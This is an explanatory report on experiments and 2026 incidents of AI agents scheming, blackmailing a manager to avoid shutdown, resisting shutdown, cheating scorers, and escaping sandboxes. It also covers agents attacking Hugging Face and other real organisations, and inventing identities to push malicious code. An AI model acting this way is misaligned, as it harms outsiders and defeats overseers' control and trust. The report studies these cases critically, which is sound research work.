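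The objection is right about the model's own tendencies. But the result still matters to inspectors, because it shows what the model can do for whoever controls its instructions. A developer who wanted a model to look harmless could give it the same instruction before a safety inspection.

Ordering a model to evade a safeguard is also a sensible way to test the safeguard. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*, models of the Astra class, OpenAI's most capable, could evade automated monitoring of their reasoning, largely in tests that instructed them to do so. OpenAI said it took the trend seriously anyway. It was right to, because a monitor that works only on cooperative models gives little protection.

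Changing the wording of a task can also help show whether an agent cheats out of obedience or for its own reasons. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) contains 40 scenarios, nearly half of them in healthcare and drug trials, and each comes in two versions. One version demands a result, such as a statistically significant analysis. The other only gives the agent an incentive to reach it, for example by mentioning that work which passes an automated check will probably be accepted. An agent that falsifies data only in the first version may be obeying too eagerly, while one that also does so in the second is choosing to cheat without being ordered to get the result.

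### A goal above everything else

In December 2024 Apollo Research, a London organisation that tests models for deception, published its tests of scheming, meaning the covert pursuit of goals that a model's developers or users don't share. In one setup, the researchers told a model to achieve a goal, such as making public transport more efficient, at all costs because "nothing else matters". The model then came across documents showing that its developers wanted something different, and it had a chance to switch off a mechanism for overseeing it.

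Five models schemed in at least one of Apollo's scenarios: OpenAI's o1, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, Meta's Llama 3.1, and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The rates were often low. According to OpenAI's safety report on o1, the model disabled oversight 5 percent of the time. However, o1 kept up the deception in more than 85 percent of its answers to follow-up questions.

When Apollo gave models a goal but left out the instruction to put it above everything else, they rarely schemed. Critics can therefore say that the researchers nearly requested the scheming, but an employee told that "nothing else matters" doesn't usually take it as permission to disable the office alarm and lie about it. People who use AI agents write emphatic instructions all the time, so developers need models that interpret them sensibly. Apollo's result is good evidence that the models of 2024 sometimes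 failed to do so, but weak evidence that they had goals of their own.

A newer and much larger study, *SchemeArena* (Ruan, Nair and colleagues, September 2026), separates the factors better. It contains 400 scenarios in which an agent has a harmless short-term task, such as office programming, and the tools to do it. The researchers could add a long-term goal such as self-preservation, a threat of replacement, hints about how to pursue the goal, or a notice that somebody was watching.

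Of these, the long-term goal raised the rate of scheming most in all five agents that Ruan and colleagues tested. The Qwen models, made by the Chinese company Alibaba, schemed almost every time after a light hint, while o1 and o4-mini needed detailed hints to reach similar rates. They interpret this as the difference between a tendency to scheme and the ability to carry a scheme out. Telling agents that only their actions were under observation did not reliably deter them, and in several models it raised the rate of scheming.

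The agents also schemed to a "non-trivial" degree with all four ingredients removed. This is the study's most worrying result and the hardest to interpret, because Ruan and colleagues kept a scenario only if at least one of four models had schemed in it. Their scenarios therefore can't show how often scheming happens in ordinary work. They also intended every short-term task to be solvable honestly, but human reviewers of a sample of 40 scenarios rated solvability at only 2.70 out of 4, the lowest of their reported ratings. If some tasks could not be done honestly, part of the scheming may have been a poor way of coping with an impossible task.

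### A threat or a conflict

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (June 2025) dropped the "at all costs" instruction and pressured models through their circumstances instead. Aengus Lynch and colleagues gave models control of a fictional company's e-mail. A model could learn from the messages that a manager was having an affair and planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. The company's plans also conflicted with the model's assigned goal. The researchers tested 16 models from several developers, and many threatened to reveal the affair unless the manager cancelled the shutdown.

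| Model | Runs in which it blackmailed the manager |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% |

With both the conflict and the threat removed, only two models still resorted to blackmail, Gemini 2.5 Flash in 3 percent of runs and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 1 percent. In further versions, a conflict or a threat alone led some models to harmful behaviour. The pressure therefore caused most of the blackmail, but that doesn't make the behaviour harmless. Companies replace their software and change their plans, so an agent that reads the office e-mail could face either situation without anyone having arranged it.

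The team also tested instructions that included a ban on using personal information as leverage, which reduced the blackmail rate from 96 to 37 percent. The remaining blackmail is hard to explain as obedience, because the instructions forbade it.

Another version asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test. It blackmailed the manager in 55.1 percent of the runs where it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5 percent of those where it wrote that it was a test. Western Sydney University's *AI systems can easily lie and deceive us* reports more generally that models misbehave less when their reasoning shows they have guessed they are in a test. However, the researchers did not assign the belief. The model arrived at it in its own reasoning, and whatever led it to write "this is real" may also have made blackmail more likely, so the difference does not by itself show that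 tests understate the danger.

A small rerun in June 2026 had a very different result. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026), a paper on a method for improving models' ethical reasoning, tested four models on two of Lynch's published scenarios, blackmail and corporate espionage, in 48 runs. Every model clearly refused in the espionage scenario. In the blackmail scenario, the finished answers were refusals, and the ones that ran out of space were heading for a refusal.

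The improvement might come from better training, but the scenarios had been public for a year, so the models' training data may have included them. The paper calls for "harder, less-public scenarios". The sample is also small. If all four models had the same true blackmail rate, 24 runs with no blackmail would be compatible with a rate of up to about 12 percent.

### Shutdown and the wording of the request

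Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, an American group that studies dangerous AI capabilities, tested whether models would let someone switch them off. They gave 13 models a list of mathematics problems, and each model had to run a command to get the next one. Partway through, the model received a message that running the command again would shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. Three of the most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted in 88 to 95 percent of runs. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026), by a philosopher who doubts that such results support fears of a catastrophe, describes the experiment in detail.

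The instructions conflicted, since the model had a task to finish and a notice that it would be unable to finish it. Schlatter's team tried clearing this up in several ways:

- Telling the models to allow the shutdown reduced resistance to 0 percent in GPT-5 and 2 percent in o3, but only to 72 percent in Grok 4.
- Adding that this held even if it interrupted the task left Grok 4 at 67 percent.
- Saying that the shutdown took priority over "literally any other instruction" left it at 2 percent.

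Researchers at Google DeepMind then ran their own version with three leading models. When they told the models exactly how to let the shutdown happen, by continuing to ask for the next problem, the resistance disappeared. It also disappeared when they gave a reason for the shutdown, even though the reason was that a more capable system would replace the model.

Ambiguity therefore explains nearly all of the resistance from GPT-5 and o3. It explains less of Grok 4's, since that model still resisted two-thirds of the time after the researchers had said which instruction took priority. Thorstad treats Grok 4 as one unusually risky model among thirteen, and he reads most of the other results as evidence against widespread resistance. He also points out that nothing harmful depended on the shutdown in this experiment, so it provides little evidence about a model whose continued operation would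 be a disaster.

Ambiguity explains the behaviour well but only partly excuses it. Microsoft's advice to avoid untrusted software was also clear, and its customers still made mistakes. Someone who urgently needs to stop an agent may not word the request as carefully as the DeepMind team did. Thorstad himself concludes that people should take care to make shutdown requests clear and give reasons for them.

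### An ordinary task

AISI has found that models can misbehave without a threat or an overriding goal. In its cybersecurity tests, models attack simulated computers to find a hidden piece of text, under rules about what they may and may not do. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that all five models in one study sometimes used shortcuts or forbidden methods. GPT-5.4 cheated most, in 67 of 475 runs (14.1 percent), and Claude Mythos Preview least, in 7.8 percent.

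These rates are better estimates of ordinary behaviour than the blackmail rates, because AISI built the tasks to measure skill, not to provoke cheating. But they come from one kind of work, and a model asked to break into a computer may treat rules differently from a model asked to write a letter. An unclear boundary in the task can also make an honest attempt look like cheating.

AISI published a more serious result about GPT-6 Astra on 28 September 2026. The model was supposed to run a security test on a limited set of targets inside a simulation. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* reports that the researchers also gave it a summary of earlier failed attempts. Astra completed a supply-chain attack on targets outside the test in 29.2 percent of runs, planting malicious code in software that other people rely on. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3 percent of runs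 and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Astra also invented false identities to deceive the simulated developers who reviewed its code.

OpenAI had grounds to complain about the conditions. AISI had switched off the classifiers, separate programs that block dangerous cyber activity, and acknowledged that OpenAI's standard safeguards are there to stop this behaviour. But classifiers don't affect what a model attempts, so testing how the model itself behaves requires removing them, just as testing what Windows 98 allowed a trojan to do required switching off the antivirus program.

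Unclear instructions explain only part of the result. AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed, local parts of the simulation were within bounds, and Astra still occasionally completed an attack. It often asked for permission first, which neither older model did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes took this as approval even after noting in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. AISI's main reservation was that the model may have recognised the simulation and behaved differently because of it.

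Other evidence makes Astra look safer than Sol. Based on its own alignment tests, OpenAI rated Astra less likely than Sol to break security and safety restrictions. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* describes a broader simulation of 54,218 tasks that produced 34 serious flags for Astra, about one task in 1,600, compared with 73 for Sol. These figures can be consistent with AISI's result, because a model may break rules less often across thousands of varied tasks and more often in the one situation AISI examined. AISI's figure is more useful for deciding whether to let Astra run security tests unsupervised.

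### The charge that the tests are contrived

Summerfield and colleagues compare research on scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language. A chimpanzee named Washoe signed "water bird" on first seeing a swan, and her trainers took this as the beginnings of grammar. Herb Terrace later recorded every exchange between another chimpanzee, Nim, and his trainers, and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting Nim to make the right signs.

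They complain that researchers on scheming rely on striking anecdotes, leave out proper comparisons, have no clear theory of what would count as scheming, and describe models as if they had human intentions. The anecdote they criticise most comes from OpenAI's report on GPT-4, in which the model tried to trick a worker on TaskRabbit, an odd-job site, by claiming to be blind. The story became famous, but few people who repeated it mentioned that a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and done the web browsing.

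They suggest replacing the menacing story in the shutdown tests with a dull one. If researchers instructed a model to recommend one dessert but also told it that another was better, and the model wavered, nobody would call that a threat to humanity, although the conflict has the same structure. They also point out that the researchers behind the blackmail study admit in their supplementary notes to blocking other ways out and applying strong pressure. They argue that the study shows models can produce blackmail, but provides little evidence of how often this would happen in a less contrived setting.

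They also compare a model to an actor, whose convincing performance as a gangster tells us nothing about how the actor behaves at home. The comparison works for a chatbot writing a story, but less well for an agent with a real e-mail account, because the agent's threat reaches the manager whether or not the model was in some sense acting.

Summerfield and colleagues consider the objection that a model able to scheme on command is dangerous even if it never does so unprompted. They answer that this risk is of a different order, because if models are fully compliant, "you can tell them what to do". But other people can tell them what to do too, as EchoLeak showed in Microsoft's Copilot, so a perfectly obedient model would be an easy target for prompt injection.

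Another reply is that a single example can be worth publishing because it shows that something is possible. Jérémy Scheurer and colleagues defended an experiment this way after a model made an illegal insider trade and then concealed it. They called the result an "existence proof" and drew no conclusion about how likely the behaviour was. cDc could have said the same about Back Orifice. Summerfield and colleagues accept that such examples are useful for highlighting risks, but note that other people later cite them as stronger evidence than they are.

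The most substantial reply came from the same institute. In *Propensity Inference* (April 2026), Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues accept much of the criticism. They acknowledge that the first versions of their tests typically produced no misbehaviour and that they had to change the tests to get any, which they believe is common in the field. They therefore studied what makes a model misbehave more or less, rather than how often it misbehaves.

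They built 11 test situations and varied 12 conditions independently. Six were "strategic", meaning that they affected whether misbehaviour would serve the model's goals, such as a threat of replacement or a conflict with its human employers. The other six, such as the date or the wording of general instructions, did not. They collected 628,653 samples from 23 models and measured each condition by its effect on the odds of misbehaviour:

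```
odds = p / (1 − p)

p = 33%   odds ≈ 0.5
p = 50%   odds = 1      (twice as high)
p =  1%   odds ≈ 0.0101
p =  2%   odds ≈ 0.0204 (about twice as high)
```

On this scale, a rise from 1 to 2 percent is roughly equal to one from 33 to 50 percent, which is useful when some models almost never misbehave and others often do. Giving the model a goal, or putting its goal in conflict with the humans', raised the odds of misbehavior by a factor of about 1.5, according to AISI's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?*, a summary of the study. That would raise misbehavior from 5 percent of runs to about 7 percent.

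Strategic conditions explained about half of the behaviour changes that the researchers could account for, though AISI concedes that this share depends partly on which conditions they chose. Plain instructions mattered about as much. Telling a model not to do things humans would disapprove of was among the most effective changes. Surprisingly, it made little difference whether the misbehaviour would have achieved anything, which counts against the idea that the model was calculating how to reach its goal. Järviniemi and colleagues caution that they described this condition less prominently than the threats and conflicts.

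A contrived test can also mislead its own designers. Suppose, with invented figures, that researchers write 40 versions of a scenario in which a model faces replacement, and that the true rate of misbehaviour is 5 percent in every one. If they run each version 20 times, there is a 96 percent chance that at least one version will show misbehaviour in at least three runs, a rate of 15 percent or more. If they then choose that version, remove the threat and run it again, the rate will probably fall back towards 5 percent, and the threat will seem to have caused the misbehaviour even though it had no effect.

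To avoid this, Järviniemi and colleagues tried out each change on randomly chosen combinations of conditions and randomly chosen models. Ruan and colleagues selected their *SchemeArena* scenarios with the long-term goal and a light hint switched on, so selection may explain some of the fall they saw when these were off. The fall they describe is probably too large for selection to explain all of it.

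Some results were hard to interpret despite careful measurement. Recent Claude models reacted most strongly to a conflict of goals, mainly in a test where a user asked the model to send an urgent e-mail opposing a purchase. The researchers counted a failure to send it as misbehaviour, but they found in the transcripts that the models had often stopped to ask the user for clarification, which may be sensible when people disagree.

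Järviniemi and colleagues do not claim to have answered the objection that the tests are artificial. They still tuned their situations to produce misbehaviour, and some models wrote in their reasoning that they were probably in a test. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, counted nearly 700 incidents of scheming among more than 18,000 transcripts that people had shared on X, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *AI Systems Show Rising Tendency to Ignore Instructions, Study Finds*. These transcripts come from real use rather than tests, but people are more likely to post a conversation that went wrong.

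## AI agents that acted without authorisation in 2026

The transcripts on X show only what users chose to post. Developers' reports on their own incidents give more detail, because the investigators could read the agents' commands and reasoning. Between April and July 2026, agents under test at OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI attacked real organisations or people that nobody had told them to attack. The testers blamed both their own test setups and the models.

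### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill with 898 tasks. In each task, an agent must use a known weakness in a program to retrieve a hidden code. OpenAI ran the agents on isolated virtual computers without internet access. To measure the models' full ability, it left off the classifiers, standing instructions and automatic reviewer that restrain its commercial products.

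The sandboxes could still install software from a store inside OpenAI's network. Agents found they could leave messages for one another there, and used flaws in the store to reach the internet. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted about 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

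About 700 of these agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and data. They ran commands on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report. Hugging Face announced a break-in on 16 July, but OpenAI did not link it to its own agents until 20 July.

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flags from public information, so they did not need Hugging Face to find them. Under their instructions, however, they would fail if they used any weakness except the intended one, and they expected the scorer to read the record of their work. Many hoped to learn from data on Hugging Face how to fool the scorer. OpenAI's scorer did not read the record, so they could have passed by submitting the calculated flags.

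In July OpenAI said that the models were acting "in pursuit of solving the evaluation problem" (Fortune, 2026). That was a generous description of an attempt to deceive the scorer. A month later, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) called the behaviour misaligned and named cheating as a primary cause, but emphasised the search for solutions. Wijk and colleagues used software to classify 100 agents that joined at the peak. The main motive was classified as understanding the scorer for about 60 of them, and as finding solutions or other agents' attempts for about 30.

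Many agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One justified going ahead with "task impossible, peers doing it." A few refused, and one vetoed a plan to e-mail the owner of a dataset. But of the 533 agents active on the message board as the attack grew, over 90 percent took part, and the investigators found none that tried to alert a human.

OpenAI set the dates the outside investigation covered, agreed its seven questions with the investigators, and could remove confidential information from their report. The investigators took no payment, but they had only six days on site and could not run the internal model behind most of the attack. They relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse about 1,300 long transcripts, although agents using that model had joined the attack. They warned that its summaries might be too charitable and that they could not rule out deception. The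 figures on motives are therefore rough, but Hugging Face discovered the break-in independently.

### Anthropic's three break-ins

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported six runs in which Claude models broke into the systems of three organisations. Each run was a fictional hacking exercise with a hidden flag. The models had their usual safety training but no classifiers or live monitoring.

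Anthropic's prompt told them that they were in a simulation without internet access. Because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that supplied the test environment, the connection was open. Three models responded differently to signs that their targets were real:

- **Claude Opus 4.7** attacked a company that shared its name with the fictional target, and reached a database containing several hundred rows of real data. It recognised in all four runs that the company was real, but never stopped for that reason.
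- **Claude Mythos 5** published a malicious package in a public registry of Python software, and 15 real systems ran it. The model had written that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then decided that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026.
- **An internal research model** scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the company had nothing to do with the exercise.

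Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. This rate is a poor estimate of how often Claude attacks real systems when it can reach them, because Anthropic does not say how many runs had an open connection.

### AISI's 122 runs

AISI opened the internet connection on purpose. From 25 to 28 July it ran seven models on simulated networks, with the developers' cyber classifiers off and no live monitoring of what the agents did. In 10 of 122 runs, AISI's *Incident Report* found 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. AISI's totals give these figures for each model:

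| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

The runs were not independent, and most of the 19 actions came from one sustained effort, so 21 percent may overstate how likely Mythos 5 is to start such an attack. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had created.

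An agent tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project. It invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer to approve the code, and edited its earlier messages to look harmless when someone challenged it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but said the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases.

AISI could not establish when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people, but nobody had told it to deceive anyone. Two months later, AISI published a simulated test of GPT-6 Astra that involved a similar supply-chain attack. By then, a developer could hardly dismiss the scenario as far-fetched.

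### How much the setup explains

Microsoft could blame users for running Back Orifice, but in these incidents the people giving the instructions worked for the developers, their partner or AISI, and none had asked for an attack on an outsider. A developer that blames the setup is therefore mostly blaming itself. Anthropic accepted this in practice, writing that it would approach the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone".

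**Missing safeguards.** After the attack, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model breaks into outside systems during ExploitGym. It found that adding the instructions and surrounding software from its products could cut the rate more than a hundredfold. This is good evidence that the setup mattered, but OpenAI called the experiments preliminary, and its wording ("could") doesn't establish how large the reduction usually is.

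A hundredfold reduction would have cut the 700 attackers to about seven. Seven agents might never have found one another, but one agent started the main message board and one found the first working Hugging Face credentials. With fewer willing agents, the attack would have been less likely but still possible.

OpenAI also said that its system for monitoring models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, had it been running on these tests. But when another monitoring tool flagged suspicious network activity on 27 June, OpenAI's staff traced it to ExploitGym agents using the software store as a message board, and the staff on call advised that stopping the test was unnecessary.

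**Impossible tasks.** No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, yet those made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore far more likely to come up there than one that some model had solved:

```
(0.93 / 198) ÷ (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47
```

Working time may explain part of this difference, since an agent that solves its task stops, while one that is stuck keeps looking around. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join the board the longer they worked. Still, impossible tasks better explain why so many agents began looking for ways to cheat than why they attacked another company. An agent could also have reported that it was stuck.

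AISI has more direct evidence on this point. In some of its runs, a badly configured prompt led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. In others, the agent had everything it needed to solve the task as intended and still went outside the task.

Anthropic called its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" than a failure of the model's alignment, the harness being the software around the model. Claude was partly like someone who runs a trojan thinking it is a game, because Anthropic had told it that nothing it could reach was real. This explanation fits the internal model well, since that model stopped when it understood that what it could reach was real.

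The explanation fits Mythos 5 less well, because that model recognised the danger and then found reasons to discount it. Anthropic said the lengths the model went to were not ideal behaviour, whatever it believed. The explanation is weakest for Opus 4.7. In two of its four runs, that model wrote that the real company must be part of the exercise, but a realistic exercise does not normally include a company that does not know about it.

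Mythos 5 also misbehaved at AISI, which reports no false statement about the internet in its prompts. AISI said it had not told its agents to leave outsiders alone because such instructions had not seemed necessary for models with alignment training. Its mistake in the setup was to trust the models.

### How much the model explains

OpenAI had trained the internal model for research, to be persistent and to work with other agents. Wijk and colleagues understood that it was not a model organism. But when OpenAI later reviewed the training, it found that the training had also rewarded cheating. One agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It exploited a weakness in the test, copied the original into its answer and received a high reward.

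Attempts to probe the surrounding systems and the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication between agents both became more common during one of the training runs that produced the internal model. OpenAI said that rewarding such behaviour may have contributed to the attack. The company seems to have strengthened a fault by accident, whereas Hubinger's team had planted one in its models deliberately. The METR and Redwood investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, so nobody outside OpenAI has checked this account.

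About 5 percent of the agents involved ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, so the fault was not limited to one prototype and matters to customers. One of these agents copied private data from Hugging Face into a public dataset. The agents running Sol did not have the classifiers used in the commercial product, but classifiers do more to limit what a model succeeds in doing than what it attempts.

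The agents also took orders from the wrong source. One paused because its user had authorised an attack only on the test target. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated the post as authorisation. Prompt injection exploits a similar weakness, and better sandboxes would not remove that weakness from an assistant that reads strangers' e-mails.

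### Work that was not a hacking test

OpenAI's technical report described the attack as "an outlier scenario" that depended on impossible tasks, persistence and messages from other agents. The attack's scale was unusual, but these factors had appeared separately two months earlier, during training on tasks unrelated to hacking.

On 8 May an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive. It had no internet access, so the task was impossible, which OpenAI had not intended. The agent tried and failed to reach the files by breaking through the internal software store. Four days later, an agent missing a protein database file left a note in the store asking other agents to upload it. By 26 May agents had used a flaw in the store to reach the internet.

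In another training task, an agent had to publish a post with a particular timestamp on a practice social network. The page had no way to set the time, so the agent gave itself full control of the computer and changed it. Nobody had threatened these agents or given them a goal to put above everything else. But they were in training, where success earned a reward, and their tasks were broken in ways that a human assistant would probably have mentioned.

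The case closest to everyday work involved another OpenAI model, which a limited group inside the company was using for long tasks. During an internal evaluation, it worked on a public challenge to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and found a useful improvement. OpenAI had told it to report results only in Slack, the office messaging service. The challenge's instructions asked people to submit results on GitHub, a public site for sharing code, and the model submitted its results there instead.

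The OpenAI model took about an hour to get around its sandbox and use GitHub, according to IT Brief. Earlier models had given up at that point. Conflicting instructions may explain why the model chose GitHub, but not why it bypassed a restriction. OpenAI acknowledged in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) that its tests before internal release had missed such failures. It paused access to the model, used the failures to design new tests and then restored limited access.

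### What the incidents say about customers' use

None of these agents was working for a customer, and AISI saw "no clear indication" of similar activity outside testing. Anthropic and OpenAI both said the safeguards on their public products would have blocked or flagged the behaviour. These are the companies' own judgements, but they are plausible because most of the attacks used techniques that the safeguards are designed to detect.

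The lack of reports from ordinary use is weak reassurance. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had noticed the break-in. OpenAI took more than a week to discover that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, even though it had records of their activity. A customer whose agent exceeded its instructions in a smaller way might never find out.

The Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because internal tests found that it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. The decision suggests that OpenAI took the test results seriously, although it also had its reputation to consider after July. It does not show how often the model would have overstepped when used by customers.
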